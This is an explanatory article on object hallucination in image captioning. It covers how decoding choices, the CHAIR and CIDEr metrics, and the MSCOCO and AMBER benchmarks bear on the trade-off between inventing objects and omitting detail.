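# The trade-off between hallucination and caption quality when decoding favours confident outputs

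## What are captioning, decoding and object hallucination?

Image captioning means automatically writing text that describes a picture. It uses computer vision to recognise what the picture contains and language modelling to describe it in grammatical sentences. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) suggests that captioning could help visually impaired people understand images on the web. Captioning systems sometimes name things that the picture does not contain, a well-known fault that is serious for these readers. One remedy leaves the trained model as it is and changes only how a program picks words from the model's predictions, so that the text stays close to what the model is most confident about. This usually makes the caption plainer or less complete.

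### Next-token probabilities

A captioning model builds its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the image and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. In the system of Vinyals and colleagues, one neural network turned the image into a list of numbers, and a second network started from those numbers and predicted the words in order. The probability of a whole caption is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

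p(caption | image) = p(token 1 | image) × p(token 2 | image, token 1) × p(token 3 | image, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts the networks to give captions written by people a high probability. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and the caption stops when the program selects it. The networks predict this token like any other, so a decoder can influence the caption's length.

Each prediction depends on the picture and on the words already written. After "a man riding a", the words "horse" and "bicycle" are likely in ordinary English even without the photograph. Researchers call this influence of the text the language prior, and it contributes heavily to the errors described below.

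### Decoding

*Decoding* is the step that uses the model's probabilities to choose an output. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses the term for any procedure that turns a trained model's output distributions into an output sequence. The same model can describe the same image differently under two decoders.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a man with an umbrella, and the caption so far is "A man holding". The next token can be "a" or "an", and a few objects can follow each. The caption ends after the object to keep the arithmetic short.

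| Next token | Token after that | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| a (0.55) | racket (0.40) | 0.2200 |
| a (0.55) | bat (0.35) | 0.1925 |
| a (0.55) | phone (0.25) | 0.1375 |
| an (0.45) | umbrella (0.90) | 0.4050 |
| an (0.45) | apple (0.10) | 0.0450 |

**Greedy decoding** takes the most probable token at every step. It picks "a", which has a probability of 0.55 against 0.45 for "an", and then "racket". The result is "A man holding a racket", with a probability of 0.22. Greedy decoding never revises an earlier choice, so once it has written "a" it can't produce "an umbrella", although "an umbrella" is almost twice as probable as "a racket".

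**Sampling** draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Over many runs it would write "a racket" 22 percent of the time and "an umbrella" about 40 percent of the time. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "a" rises from 0.55 to about 0.60, and "umbrella" after "an" rises from 0.90 to about 0.99. At a temperature of 2, they fall to about 0.53 and 0.75. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, temperature is not itself a decoding algorithm and can be used with any of them. It has no effect on greedy decoding because it doesn't change how the tokens rank.

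Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the share of the likeliest caption, "an umbrella", to just under 40 percent and raises the share of "a racket" from 22 to about 28 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which produces "a racket" every time.

**Beam search** keeps several partial texts at once. With a beam of two, the program keeps both "a" (0.55) and "an" (0.45) after the first step. It then extends each of them in every possible way, compares all five pairs, and keeps the two most probable, "an umbrella" (0.405) and "a racket" (0.22). When both have ended, it returns the more probable one, "A man holding an umbrella". Real programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives the same ranking. Beam search usually finds more probable texts than greedy decoding, but it can still miss the most probable one, because it never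 returns to a partial text it has dropped.

Vinyals and colleagues used a beam of 20. When they reduced it to one, which is greedy decoding, their scores fell by an average of 2 points on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human captions.

### Pushing decoding toward confident outputs

In this literature, an output is *confident* when the model gives it a high probability or when the probability at each step is concentrated on a few tokens. A confident output can still be false. In the example, the umbrella was both the likelier phrase and the right one, but the model could as easily have given a higher probability to a racket that was not there.

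A decoder can favour confident outputs by using a lower temperature or a wider beam to choose likelier text. As the example shows, favouring likely tokens one at a time can produce a different caption from favouring a likely whole sentence. Very wide beams are also likely to produce generic or short text, according to the University of Maryland slides.

Decoding can also penalise uncertainty directly. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) changed the score that beam search uses to rank partial captions. They subtracted an uncertainty term, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from the log probability. The uncertainty term measures how widely the model spreads its predictions. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary beam search. In the umbrella example, three objects share the probability after "a", while a single object has 0.90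 of it after "an", so the penalty would be larger for captions that begin with "a".

A third way is to stop early. The program adds a constant, the *EOS bias*, to the raw score of the end-of-sequence token at every step. Suppose that after "A man holding an umbrella" the model gives a probability of 0.4 to ending the caption and 0.6 to continuing with "beside". A bias of 1 would raise the probability of ending to about 0.64, so a greedy decoder would stop there instead of going on to name what is beside the man. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) uses this single setting to test how much of the reduction in hallucination seen in specially trained models an ordinary model can match by ending its captions sooner.

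### Object hallucination

In language generation, *hallucination* means text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the most inclusive and standard definition. For a caption, the source is the image. **Object hallucination** is the narrower error of naming an object that is not in the image. Wrong colours and wrong actions do not count. Leaving out an object does not count either, since a caption is a summary.

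*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), which made object hallucination measurable, opens with two captions for one photograph. The Neural Baby Talk model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The TopDown model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone." The caption with the invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality that rewards word sequences shared with human captions of the same image, while the correct caption scored 0.54. The incorrect caption also scored higher on SPICE, another standard measure, by 0.22 to 0.13. On a third measure, METEOR, the correct caption scored slightly higher.

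The pair shows that a system can score higher on the usual measure of quality while adding something false, so quality and truthfulness need separate measurements. Because the pair was picked for the first page of a paper, it can't show how often this happens. On the standard test images, the models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested hallucinated at least one object in 7.4 to 17.7 percent of their captions.

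The hallucinated objects were seldom random. Furniture made up 20 to 50 percent of them, depending on the model, and the dining table was the most common object for all models but one. The words "sitting" and "top" often came just before a hallucinated dining table, and "kitchen" often came before a hallucinated sink. Hallucinated objects also tended to appear late, at the sixth word on average in sentences of about nine. These patterns fit next-token prediction, because by the sixth word the model has a good deal of earlier text from which to predict what usually follows.

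Beam search, which looks for a likelier sentence, generally reduced these errors. For every model with ordinary next-word training, a beam of five produced fewer of them than a smaller beam. This did not hold for some models trained directly to achieve a high CIDEr score. In one of them, the share of captions containing a hallucinated object rose from 10.8 percent under greedy decoding to 12.2 percent with a beam of five. A likelier caption is more accurate only to the extent that the model's probabilities reflect what is in the image.

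### MSCOCO

Marking the bench as an error requires knowing what is in the photograph. Most research on object hallucination gets this knowledge from **MSCOCO** (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday scenes with people, animals and household things. According to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), the images came from searching the photo site Flickr for pairs of 80 object categories, together with types of scene, to find pictures with several objects in natural surroundings. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced the images, lists 91 categories, but the 2014 release omitted 11 of them.

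Each image in the dataset has labels recording which of the 80 object categories appear in it, and five captions, each written by a different person. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of captioning methods, counts more than 120,000 images in the training and validation parts together. Researchers can use the labels to check captions automatically for invented objects from those 80 categories, and the human captions as references for scores such as CIDEr.

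The caption writers were told to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and to leave out unimportant details. A model trained on their captions also learns to write one short sentence, and a score that compares its output with those captions favours short sentences too.

### Two generations of captioning models

Captioning systems from roughly 2015 to 2021 were small networks trained mainly on MSCOCO. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) compared such models on the MSCOCO test images and found that their captions averaged 9 to 10 words, against 10.4 for the human captions. A caption that short can mention only two or three objects, so one hallucinated object makes a large part of it wrong.

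Their successors are **vision-language models**, in which a large language model, trained on large amounts of text, receives the output of an image encoder. They respond to a written instruction and can produce a paragraph or a page. In the comparison by Sarto and colleagues, six of them averaged between 22 and 124 words with their default prompts. Length depends heavily on the instruction. In *CaptionQA* (2025), a test of how useful captions are, the average was 21 words with a prompt for short captions, 317 with a simple prompt and 471 with a prompt for long ones. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of the experiments use, typically writes about a hundred words for a detailed description. Newer models write much more. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) measured 118 tokens per caption for LLaVA-1.5, 402 for Qwen3-VL and 437 for Qwen3.5.

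The choice of decoding method has changed along with caption length. Beam search works best when output length is fairly predictable, as Wang, Xu and colleagues note, and less well for open-ended text. Rohrbach and colleagues used a beam size of five, while Wang and Lai used greedy decoding.

Newer models still hallucinate objects. On 500 MSCOCO images, Wang and Lai found at least one hallucinated object in 50 percent of LLaVA-1.5's captions and 58 percent of Qwen3-VL's. Some of these are counting errors, such as the colour "orange" taken for the fruit, and without them the figures are 49 and 46 percent. These rates are much higher than the 7.4 to 17.7 percent of 2018, but a long caption names more objects and so has more chances for error. Per object mentioned, the corrected rate for Qwen3-VL is 7.2 percent, within the range of roughly 5 to 13 percent for the 2018 models. The image samples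 and counting rules differ, so the comparison is coarse, but it shows that any judgement of a hallucination rate has to account for caption length.

Decoding that favours confident outputs tends to make a model name fewer objects that are not in the image. It also tends to make captions shorter, vaguer or less complete, because it removes real objects predicted with less confidence along with the invented ones.

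## What do CHAIR and CIDEr measure, and what does each miss?

Comparing the invented objects a decoder removes with the real ones it loses requires two measures. To measure invented objects, researchers mostly use CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. They mostly measure the quality of short captions with CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation). CHAIR checks the objects a caption names against a list of what is in the picture. CIDEr compares the caption's wording with what people wrote about the same picture, without using the picture itself.

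### How CHAIR works

CHAIR has two forms, one for object mentions ("i" stands for instance) and one for whole captions ("s" stands for sentence):

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Papers usually print both as percentages, and lower is better. A short program does the counting:

1. It splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
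2. It looks each word up in a list of synonyms for the 80 MSCOCO categories, so that "player" becomes "person". It handles two-word names separately, so that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog. Words that match no category drop out.
3. It lists the objects in the picture by combining the dataset's object labels with the objects named in the human captions, which go through the same two steps. An object from either source counts as present.
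4. It marks every object in the caption that is missing from the combined list as a hallucination.

Combining the labels with human captions in the third step prevents many false alarms. The MSCOCO labels mark dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, though people call all of them "tables". With the labels alone, a caption that correctly called a coffee table a "table" would count as an error. People also leave out many objects when they write captions, so relying on the captions alone would mark real objects as invented. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, and that most of the extra errors were false alarms.

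Long captions have more chances for error, which affects CHAIRs in particular. If each mention of an object has a 5 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption with three mentions contains an invented object 14 percent of the time, and one with ten mentions does so 40 percent of the time. This mattered little for the nine-word captions of 2018, but it matters a good deal for paragraphs. Rohrbach and colleagues saw no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate in those short captions. *THRONE* (2024), a benchmark for long free-form descriptions, criticises CHAIRs for recording only whether a text contains a hallucination, so that a paragraph with one invented object scores the same as a paragraph with six.

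### How CIDEr works

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption matches the way most people describe an image. They deliberately did not measure whether people would like the caption, since the caption most similar to a typical human description is often not the one readers judge best.

The calculation begins with *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. "A man sitting" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. CIDEr uses lengths from one to four, after reducing words to their stems so that "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish". Each n-gram in a sentence gets a weight:

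weight = (times it occurs in the sentence ÷ all n-grams in the sentence) × log(number of images ÷ number of images whose human captions contain it)

The second factor favours rare n-grams. A word that occurs in the human captions of every image gets log 1, which is zero, so it has no effect. A phrase that occurs in the captions of 10 images out of 10,000 gets log 1,000, or about 6.9.

For each value of *n*, the caption and a human reference caption are now two lists of weights. CIDEr compares them by *cosine similarity*. It multiplies the two weights of each shared n-gram, adds up the results, and divides the total by the length of each list as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The similarity is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they share no n-grams. CIDEr averages it over all the references for each *n*, then over the four values of *n*. Matches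 on single words show whether the caption mentions the same things as the references, and matches on longer n-grams also reflect word order and phrasing.

Vedantam and colleagues noticed that a system could earn a high score by repeating words it was sure of in a long sentence. They therefore proposed a variant, CIDEr-D, for the MSCOCO evaluation server. It drops the stemming, gives no credit for using an n-gram more often than the reference does, and multiplies the similarity by a length factor:

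length factor = e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in words between caption and reference

CIDEr's final step multiplies the score by 10 to bring it closer to the scores of other measures, so the maximum is 10. Papers commonly report the result multiplied by 100, so a published CIDEr of 107.6 means 1.076 out of 10.

Vedantam and colleagues tested the original version of CIDEr on 1,000 photographs. They collected 50 captions for each, because they found five too few to establish how most people describe a picture. Crowd workers chose which of two candidate sentences was more similar to a human caption, and CIDEr, using 48 references, agreed with the majority choice 84 percent of the time. Agreement was 99.7 percent when both captions were written by humans but one belonged to a different image. It fell to about 72 percent, where guessing would give 50, when the choice was between two correct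 human captions or two machine captions of the same image. Two captions that differ by one invented object are much closer to these harder pairs, and MSCOCO normally supplies only five references per image.

### Three captions of one photograph

The following invented example applies both measures to the same picture. A photograph shows a man on a bench with an umbrella, and its labels are person, bench and umbrella. To keep the arithmetic short there is a single human caption, "a man sitting on a bench with an umbrella". Three systems produce these captions:

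- A: "a man sitting on a bench with a dog"
- B: "a man with an umbrella on a bench"
- C: "a man sitting on a bench"

There is no dog. Caption B is true and names all three objects, and caption C is true but leaves out the umbrella.

Let the single words "a", "an", "on" and "with" have a rarity weight of 0, "man" and "sitting" a weight of 1, and "bench", "umbrella" and "dog" a weight of 3. The squared weights of the words in the human caption add up to 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 20. Those in Caption A also add up to 20. The two captions share "man", "sitting" and "bench", whose squared weights add up to 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, so their similarity is 11 ÷ √(20 × 20) = 0.55. For longer n-grams, let every weight be 1, so that the similarity is the number of shared n-grams divided by the square root of the product of the two captions' n-gram counts.

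| | A (with a dog) | B (umbrella first) | C (stops at bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 11/√(20×20) = 0.55 | 19/√(19×20) = 0.97 | 11/√(11×20) = 0.74 |
| Two words | 6/√(8×8) = 0.75 | 5/√(7×8) = 0.67 | 5/√(5×8) = 0.79 |
| Three words | 5/√(7×7) = 0.71 | 2/√(6×7) = 0.31 | 4/√(4×7) = 0.76 |
| Four words | 4/√(6×6) = 0.67 | 0 | 3/√(3×6) = 0.71 |
| Average (CIDEr) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Length factor | 1 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
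| CIDEr-D, out of 10 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Hallucinated mentions (CHAIRi) | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Real objects named | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

CHAIR separates A from the other two. If these captions were the whole test set, CHAIRi would be 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5 percent, and CHAIRs would be 1 ÷ 3, or 33 percent. CIDEr-D scores the false caption highest and the most complete true one lowest. Caption B loses nearly all the credit for longer phrases because it has the right words in a different order.

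Suppose now that the man is wearing a hat, which the human caption does not mention, and that caption A ends "with a hat" instead. If "hat" is as rare as "dog", the CIDEr score stays the same, because CIDEr compares captions only with the reference captions. It therefore penalises a real object that no reference mentions as much as an invented one.

Under the original formula, C beats A by 0.75 to 0.67, but the length factor removes that lead because C is three words shorter than the human caption. This matters for training because a system that is unsure what is beside the man loses nothing here by guessing a dog, while a correct guess of "with an umbrella" would have scored the full 10. Other weights would change the figures, but the system has an incentive to guess whenever a short caption lowers the score about as much as a wrong ending does.

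### Training for CIDEr

CHAIR and CIDEr broadly agree across models. In tests by Rohrbach and colleagues, among models with ordinary training, the one with the lowest CIDEr (90.8) also had the highest CHAIRs (17.7 percent), and those with higher CIDEr tended to have lower CHAIRs. But the agreement is loose. Neural Baby Talk, which builds its sentences around detected objects, had the lowest CHAIRs (7.4 percent), but two other models beat its CIDEr of 105.1.

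The agreement weakens further when developers train a model to raise its CIDEr score directly. They usually do this with *self-critical sequence training*, a form of reinforcement learning that scores the model's own captions with CIDEr and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models before and after this step. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with larger models first trained on millions of image-text pairs, and also tested some of them on NoCaps, a set of images with many kinds of object that the MSCOCO captions do not cover.

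| Model and test images | CIDEr before → after | CHAIRs (%) before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN, MSCOCO | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7 → 17.7 |
| FC, MSCOCO | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4 → 14.4 |
| Att2In, MSCOCO | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8 → 12.2 |
| TopDown, MSCOCO | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 |
| TopDown-BB, MSCOCO | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3 → 10.4 |
| OSCAR Base, MSCOCO | 117.6 → 134.2 | 13.0 → 13.5 |
| VinVL Base, MSCOCO | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0 → 10.9 |
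| VinVL Large, MSCOCO | 130.8 → 140.9 | 10.5 → 10.6 |
| OFA Large, MSCOCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9 → 8.1 |
| VinVL Base, NoCaps | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2 → 32.1 |
| OFA Large, NoCaps | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2 → 12.4 |

The first five rows are from Rohrbach and colleagues and the rest from Dai and colleagues. CIDEr rose in every case. CHAIRs, the share of captions with an invented object, rose in eight of the eleven, stayed level in one and fell in two. The largest CHAIRs increase on MSCOCO was in TopDown, where it rose by more than half while CIDEr improved by 9.6 points. CHAIRs changed much less for the pre-trained models on MSCOCO, and fell for OFA. On the unfamiliar images of NoCaps, CHAIRs rose for OFA too, and for VinVL it rose from about one caption in five to nearly one in three.

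Rohrbach and colleagues suggested that CIDEr does not penalise hallucination enough. Dai and colleagues add that, after CIDEr training, models include more details that may be wrong. OFA's caption for a photograph of a dresser mentioned "a bunch of drawers" before this training and "a mirror on top" afterwards, but the photograph shows no mirror. This is consistent with the incentive to guess in the example above, though neither study isolated the length factor or any other part of the formula as the cause.

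Other changes in training lowered hallucination without improving CIDEr. Rohrbach and colleagues tested a model trained adversarially to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones. Its CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3, which would normally suggest much worse captions, but its CHAIRs also fell, from 10.7 to 8.2 percent, and human judges in an earlier study had found its sentences of comparable quality. Dai and colleagues pre-trained a model on Visual Genome, a dataset whose short captions each describe one detail of an image. CIDEr on MSCOCO barely changed, from 120.7 to 120.3, while CHAIRs fell from 11.6 to 9.8 percent there and from 33.5 to 13.9 percent on NoCaps. The model also named slightly fewer objects per caption, and Dai and colleagues describe it as more faithful but more likely to lack detail when it was not confident.

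### Forbidding the absent objects

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested CIDEr more directly. They built a second version of the TopDown model, TD-Restrict, that could not name any of the 80 kinds of object unless it was in the picture. At each step, the program looked up which objects were absent and set the log probability of their names to a very low value. Both versions used greedy decoding, so their captions were identical until TopDown was about to hallucinate.

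In one published pair of captions, TopDown's described a cat sitting on a bed, but there was no cat. TD-Restrict's described "a bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". CIDEr fell from 69.7 to 52.5, while SPICE, which compares objects, attributes and relations instead of word sequences, nearly doubled from 12.1 to 23.5. In the second pair, TopDown's caption wrongly called an animal a cat but correctly mentioned a frisbee. TD-Restrict's caption called it "a black and white animal" and did not mention the frisbee, and CIDEr fell from 37.0 to 17.4. The second caption is more accurate but less informative, and the drop in CIDEr reflects the loss of both a real object and a false one. Because the two pairs were chosen as examples, they show that CIDEr can fall when an error is removed, but not how often this happens.

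The test also showed that a hallucinated object affects the rest of the sentence. After the first hallucinated word, the two versions used different words 47.3 percent of the time. One hallucination sometimes led to another, as when a caption that mentioned a nonexistent cat went on to mention a nonexistent chair.

### Correlations with errors and with human ratings

Rohrbach and colleagues also correlated each caption's score with the absence of hallucinated objects in it. The correlation with CIDEr was 0.26 for FC, 0.23 for Att2In and 0.19 for TopDown, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures share only about 4 to 7 percent of their variation. SPICE's correlations were slightly higher, at 0.22 to 0.32. Some of the weakness is statistical, because a yes-or-no outcome can't correlate perfectly with a finely graded score. Even so, the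 correlations are far too low to infer from a caption's CIDEr score whether it contains an invented object.

Models can hallucinate at different rates even when their captions get similar scores. When Rohrbach and colleagues compared only captions with SPICE scores between 10 and 20, fewer of TopDown's captions contained hallucinated objects than FC's.

In one test, adding CHAIR to the older measures made them slightly better at predicting which captions people prefer. Crowd workers rated captions from five models for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5, with three people rating each image. CIDEr alone correlated with these ratings at 0.282. Adding 1 − CHAIRs raised the correlation to 0.321, and adding 1 − CHAIRi raised it to 0.322. The correlations for METEOR and SPICE rose by similar amounts. The gain is consistent, but every combination left most of what made people prefer one caption to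 another unexplained. Each correlation was calculated from just five captions of one image before averaging, so the individual values are noisy. The result still supports reporting two measures instead of one.

### What CHAIR leaves out

CHAIR's most basic gap is its limited vocabulary. It checks only the 80 MSCOCO categories and ignores mentions of any other object, as *Revisit What You See* (2025) notes. In TD-Restrict's corrected caption, for example, "bed" is one of the 80, but "blanket" and "pillow" are not, so CHAIR would not penalize the model for inventing either. A method can therefore lower its CHAIR score by replacing checked objects with unchecked ones.

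Wrong attributes and relations do not affect the score either, because they are not object hallucinations. The program also cannot check counts, because it records only whether a category is present. In an example from *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a picture shows one person on the left, and the caption adds another on the right. Such details are hard to check automatically. In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) restricted their hallucination detector to objects because they had no automated, reproducible way to evaluate attributes word by word.

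CHAIR's most serious gap for this subject is that it does not penalise omissions. A caption that names only one obvious object can have a CHAIR score of zero, and so can "an interesting scene", which names none. Any change that makes a model mention fewer objects will tend to lower CHAIR, whether or not the model has become better at recognising them.

Repetition can lower CHAIRi too. If a description names a person, a bench, an umbrella and an invented dog once each, CHAIRi is 1 in 4, or 25 percent. If it then mentions the person four more times, CHAIRi falls to 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent, though the description is no more accurate. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) considered this a practical problem because some methods for reducing hallucination make models repeat themselves. They measured repetition separately and found visible repetition on several models with five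 of the eight methods they compared.

Counting each kind of object once per caption fixes this. The *distinct-object hallucination rate* is the share of the different objects named in a caption that are not in the image. In the example, it stays at 25 percent however often the caption mentions the man. Wang and Lai calculate CHAIRi this way, counting only the first mention of each object. Papers often use the same name for both versions, so readers have to check which counting rule was used.

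The program also produces false positives because it matches words without regard to context. In examples from *Robustness of Internal Signals*, it reports invented people when a caption says an empty park looks like a good place for people to spend an afternoon, and an invented cat when a caption quotes the word "cat" from the print on a shirt. Wang and Lai list the colour "orange", verbs such as "seated" and "tied", which the program counts as a seat and a tie, and denials such as "no dog".

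How much these miscounts matter depends on the model and on how many true errors remain. For LLaVA-1.5, the official program reported 431 hallucinations, and Wang and Lai attributed 9 of them to miscounts involving colours, verbs and denials. For Qwen3-VL, it was 127 of 440. When they applied their own correction method to Qwen3-VL at its strongest setting, the program still reported 137 hallucinations, of which 123 were miscounts. Removing the miscounts lowered CHAIRs from 24.4 to 2.6 percent. Miscounts can have less effect on comparisons, and *Robustness of Internal Signals* reached the same conclusions with and without the word "orange".

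### Recall and coverage for long descriptions

CIDEr can supply the missing check on completeness for captions of about ten words, since a caption scores lower if it leaves out what the human writers mentioned. It cannot do so for the paragraphs that vision-language models write, because of CIDEr-D's length factor. Against a ten-word reference, a 20-word caption keeps 25 percent of its score and a 30-word caption keeps 0.4 percent. At 100 words, the factor is smaller than one in 10^48, so even a flawless description scores effectively zero. The original CIDEr has no such factor, but it also gives a lower score to text full of details that the one-sentence references do not contain.

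Research on long descriptions therefore usually replaces CIDEr with *recall*, the share of the objects in the image that the caption names. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) defines recall precisely for MSCOCO. Like CHAIR, it builds each image's reference list from the image's labels and the objects named in human captions. Recall is the number of listed categories that the captions name, totalled over all images, divided by the total number of listed categories. Images with more listed categories therefore have more influence on the score. Recall also shares CHAIR's 80-category limit, so a recall of 80 percent means that the captions name four-fifths of the listed objects, not four-fifths of everything visible.

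Some papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, with precision taken as 1 − CHAIRi. For LLaVA-1.5, Wang and Lai report a CHAIRi of 14.0 percent and a recall of 80.1 percent, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.860 × 0.801 ÷ (0.860 + 0.801), or 82.9 percent. Their paper and *ReWEIGH the Evidence* calculate F1 once from the totals, while *Revisit What You See* calculates it for every image and averages the results, which can give a different number. A gain in precision can also offset a loss of recall, so F1 alone doesn't show which of them changed.

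AMBER is a benchmark with a coverage measure built in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, gathered 1,004 images that models had not trained on, and annotators listed all the visible objects in each, including background ones such as a carpet or the floor. They also listed objects that were absent but that a model might easily imagine from the scene. A model receives the instruction "Describe this image.", and a program extracts the nouns from its answer and keeps those on the benchmark's list of objects. Four scores follow:

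- CHAIR is the share of the named objects that are not in the image.
- Cover is the share of the annotated objects that the answer names.
- Hal is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object, the counterpart of CHAIRs.
- Cog is the share of the named objects that come from the list of easily imagined ones.

AMBER calculates CHAIR and Cover for each answer and then averages the scores, whereas CHAIRi on MSCOCO normally pools the object mentions from all captions before calculating a single rate. If one answer has one false object out of two and another has none out of eight, pooling gives 10 percent and averaging gives 25 percent. The two CHAIR scores would therefore not be interchangeable even if they were calculated on the same images.

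The hallucination scores on AMBER don't measure how much of an image a caption covers. Wang and Lai found almost the same CHAIR for LLaVA-1.5 (7.7 percent) and Qwen3-VL (7.6 percent), but LLaVA-1.5 covered 51.7 percent of the annotated objects and Qwen3-VL covered 74.5 percent. Qwen3-VL also had a higher Hal (60.1 against 36.0 percent), so it looks much worse on that score alone, although it was about as accurate per object and described far more. The 2023 results had the same pattern. GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5 percent) and much higher coverage (67.1 against 49.4 percent), but a higher Hal (30.7 against 23.6 percent).

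AMBER measures coverage with a metric called Cover, but leaves it out of the overall "AMBER Score" used to rank models. That score averages 1 − CHAIR with a model's F1 on a separate set of yes-or-no questions, so a model can rise in the ranking by describing less.

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) pairs each hallucination measure with its completeness measure for six mitigation methods. The paired measures were positively correlated, at 0.73 for CHAIRs and recall on MSCOCO and 0.70 for Hal and Cover on AMBER. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) reports recall, coverage and caption length alongside hallucination rates, to check that a method has not simply produced descriptions without objects. Neither recall nor coverage measures whether the text is readable, repeats itself or describes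 the important things. CIDEr captured all three at least in part for short captions.

### Comparing scores from different studies

The same model can score quite differently in different papers. For LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters, Mañas and colleagues measured a CHAIRi of 15.1 percent and a CHAIRs of 48.9 percent, using greedy decoding and a prompt that asked for a detailed description. When they added a description of the desired answer to the prompt, the scores fell to 13.5 and 44.0 percent. With a beam of 30, they were 15.7 and 55.0 percent. Fieback and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe all objects in the image, sampled the words at random, and found a CHAIRi of 18.7 percent. They warn that such results depend strongly on the generation settings, the size of the language model and the prompt.

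These differences are as large as the improvements that many papers claim. Scores also depend on the choice of images, the rule for counting repeated mentions, and the length limit, since cutting a description short removes its last objects. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* keeps all of these constant for every method it compares, using the same 500 images, the same prompt, a maximum of 512 new tokens, and the same synonym list and scoring program.

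Published tables are often less uniform. Mañas and colleagues list eight fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, some with figures taken from other papers. For four of the eight, they could not tell from the original paper which decoder produced the scores. Six have no recall figure on MSCOCO, so for those six the table doesn't show whether a low hallucination rate came with a loss of detail. Comparisons are safest within a single study that runs every system under the same conditions, and more informative if the study also adjusts for length or compares systems at equal recall.

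Small differences in scores are also partly due to chance. With 500 captions, a CHAIRs of 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points either way. Testing two methods on the same images reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, because both caption the same easy and difficult images. Wang and Lai estimate this uncertainty by resampling their test images 2,000 times and recalculating the difference each time.

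## Why does avoiding invented objects cost detail, and what balance do readers want?

A captioning system can't identify everything in a picture with certainty, so it risks inventing objects or leaving out real ones. A simple model shows how closely these two errors are linked, and how the right balance between them depends on the harm each does to the reader.

### A threshold model

Suppose that a captioner has a list of candidate objects for a photograph and, for each one, a probability that it is present. The captioner names every object whose probability is above a threshold and leaves out the rest. Suppose also that the probabilities are *calibrated*, which means that of all the objects given a probability of 0.80, 80 percent are really there. In this invented example there are eight candidates, with these probabilities:

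0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10

The eight probabilities add up to 4.98, so on average about five of the eight objects are in the picture. With a threshold of 0.5, the captioner names the first five. Their probabilities add up to 4.23, so on average 4.23 of the mentions are correct and 5 − 4.23 = 0.77 are false. The expected hallucination rate is 0.77 ÷ 5, or 15 percent, and the expected recall is 4.23 ÷ 4.98, or 85 percent.

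| Threshold | Objects named | Real | Invented | CHAIRi | Recall | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 4.88 | 2.12 | 30% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.23 | 0.77 | 15% | 85% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.17 | 6% | 57% | 16% |

These are averages over many images with the same eight probabilities. The last column also assumes the errors are independent. At the strictest threshold, for example, the probability that all three mentions are correct is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.84, so 16 percent of captions contain an invented object.

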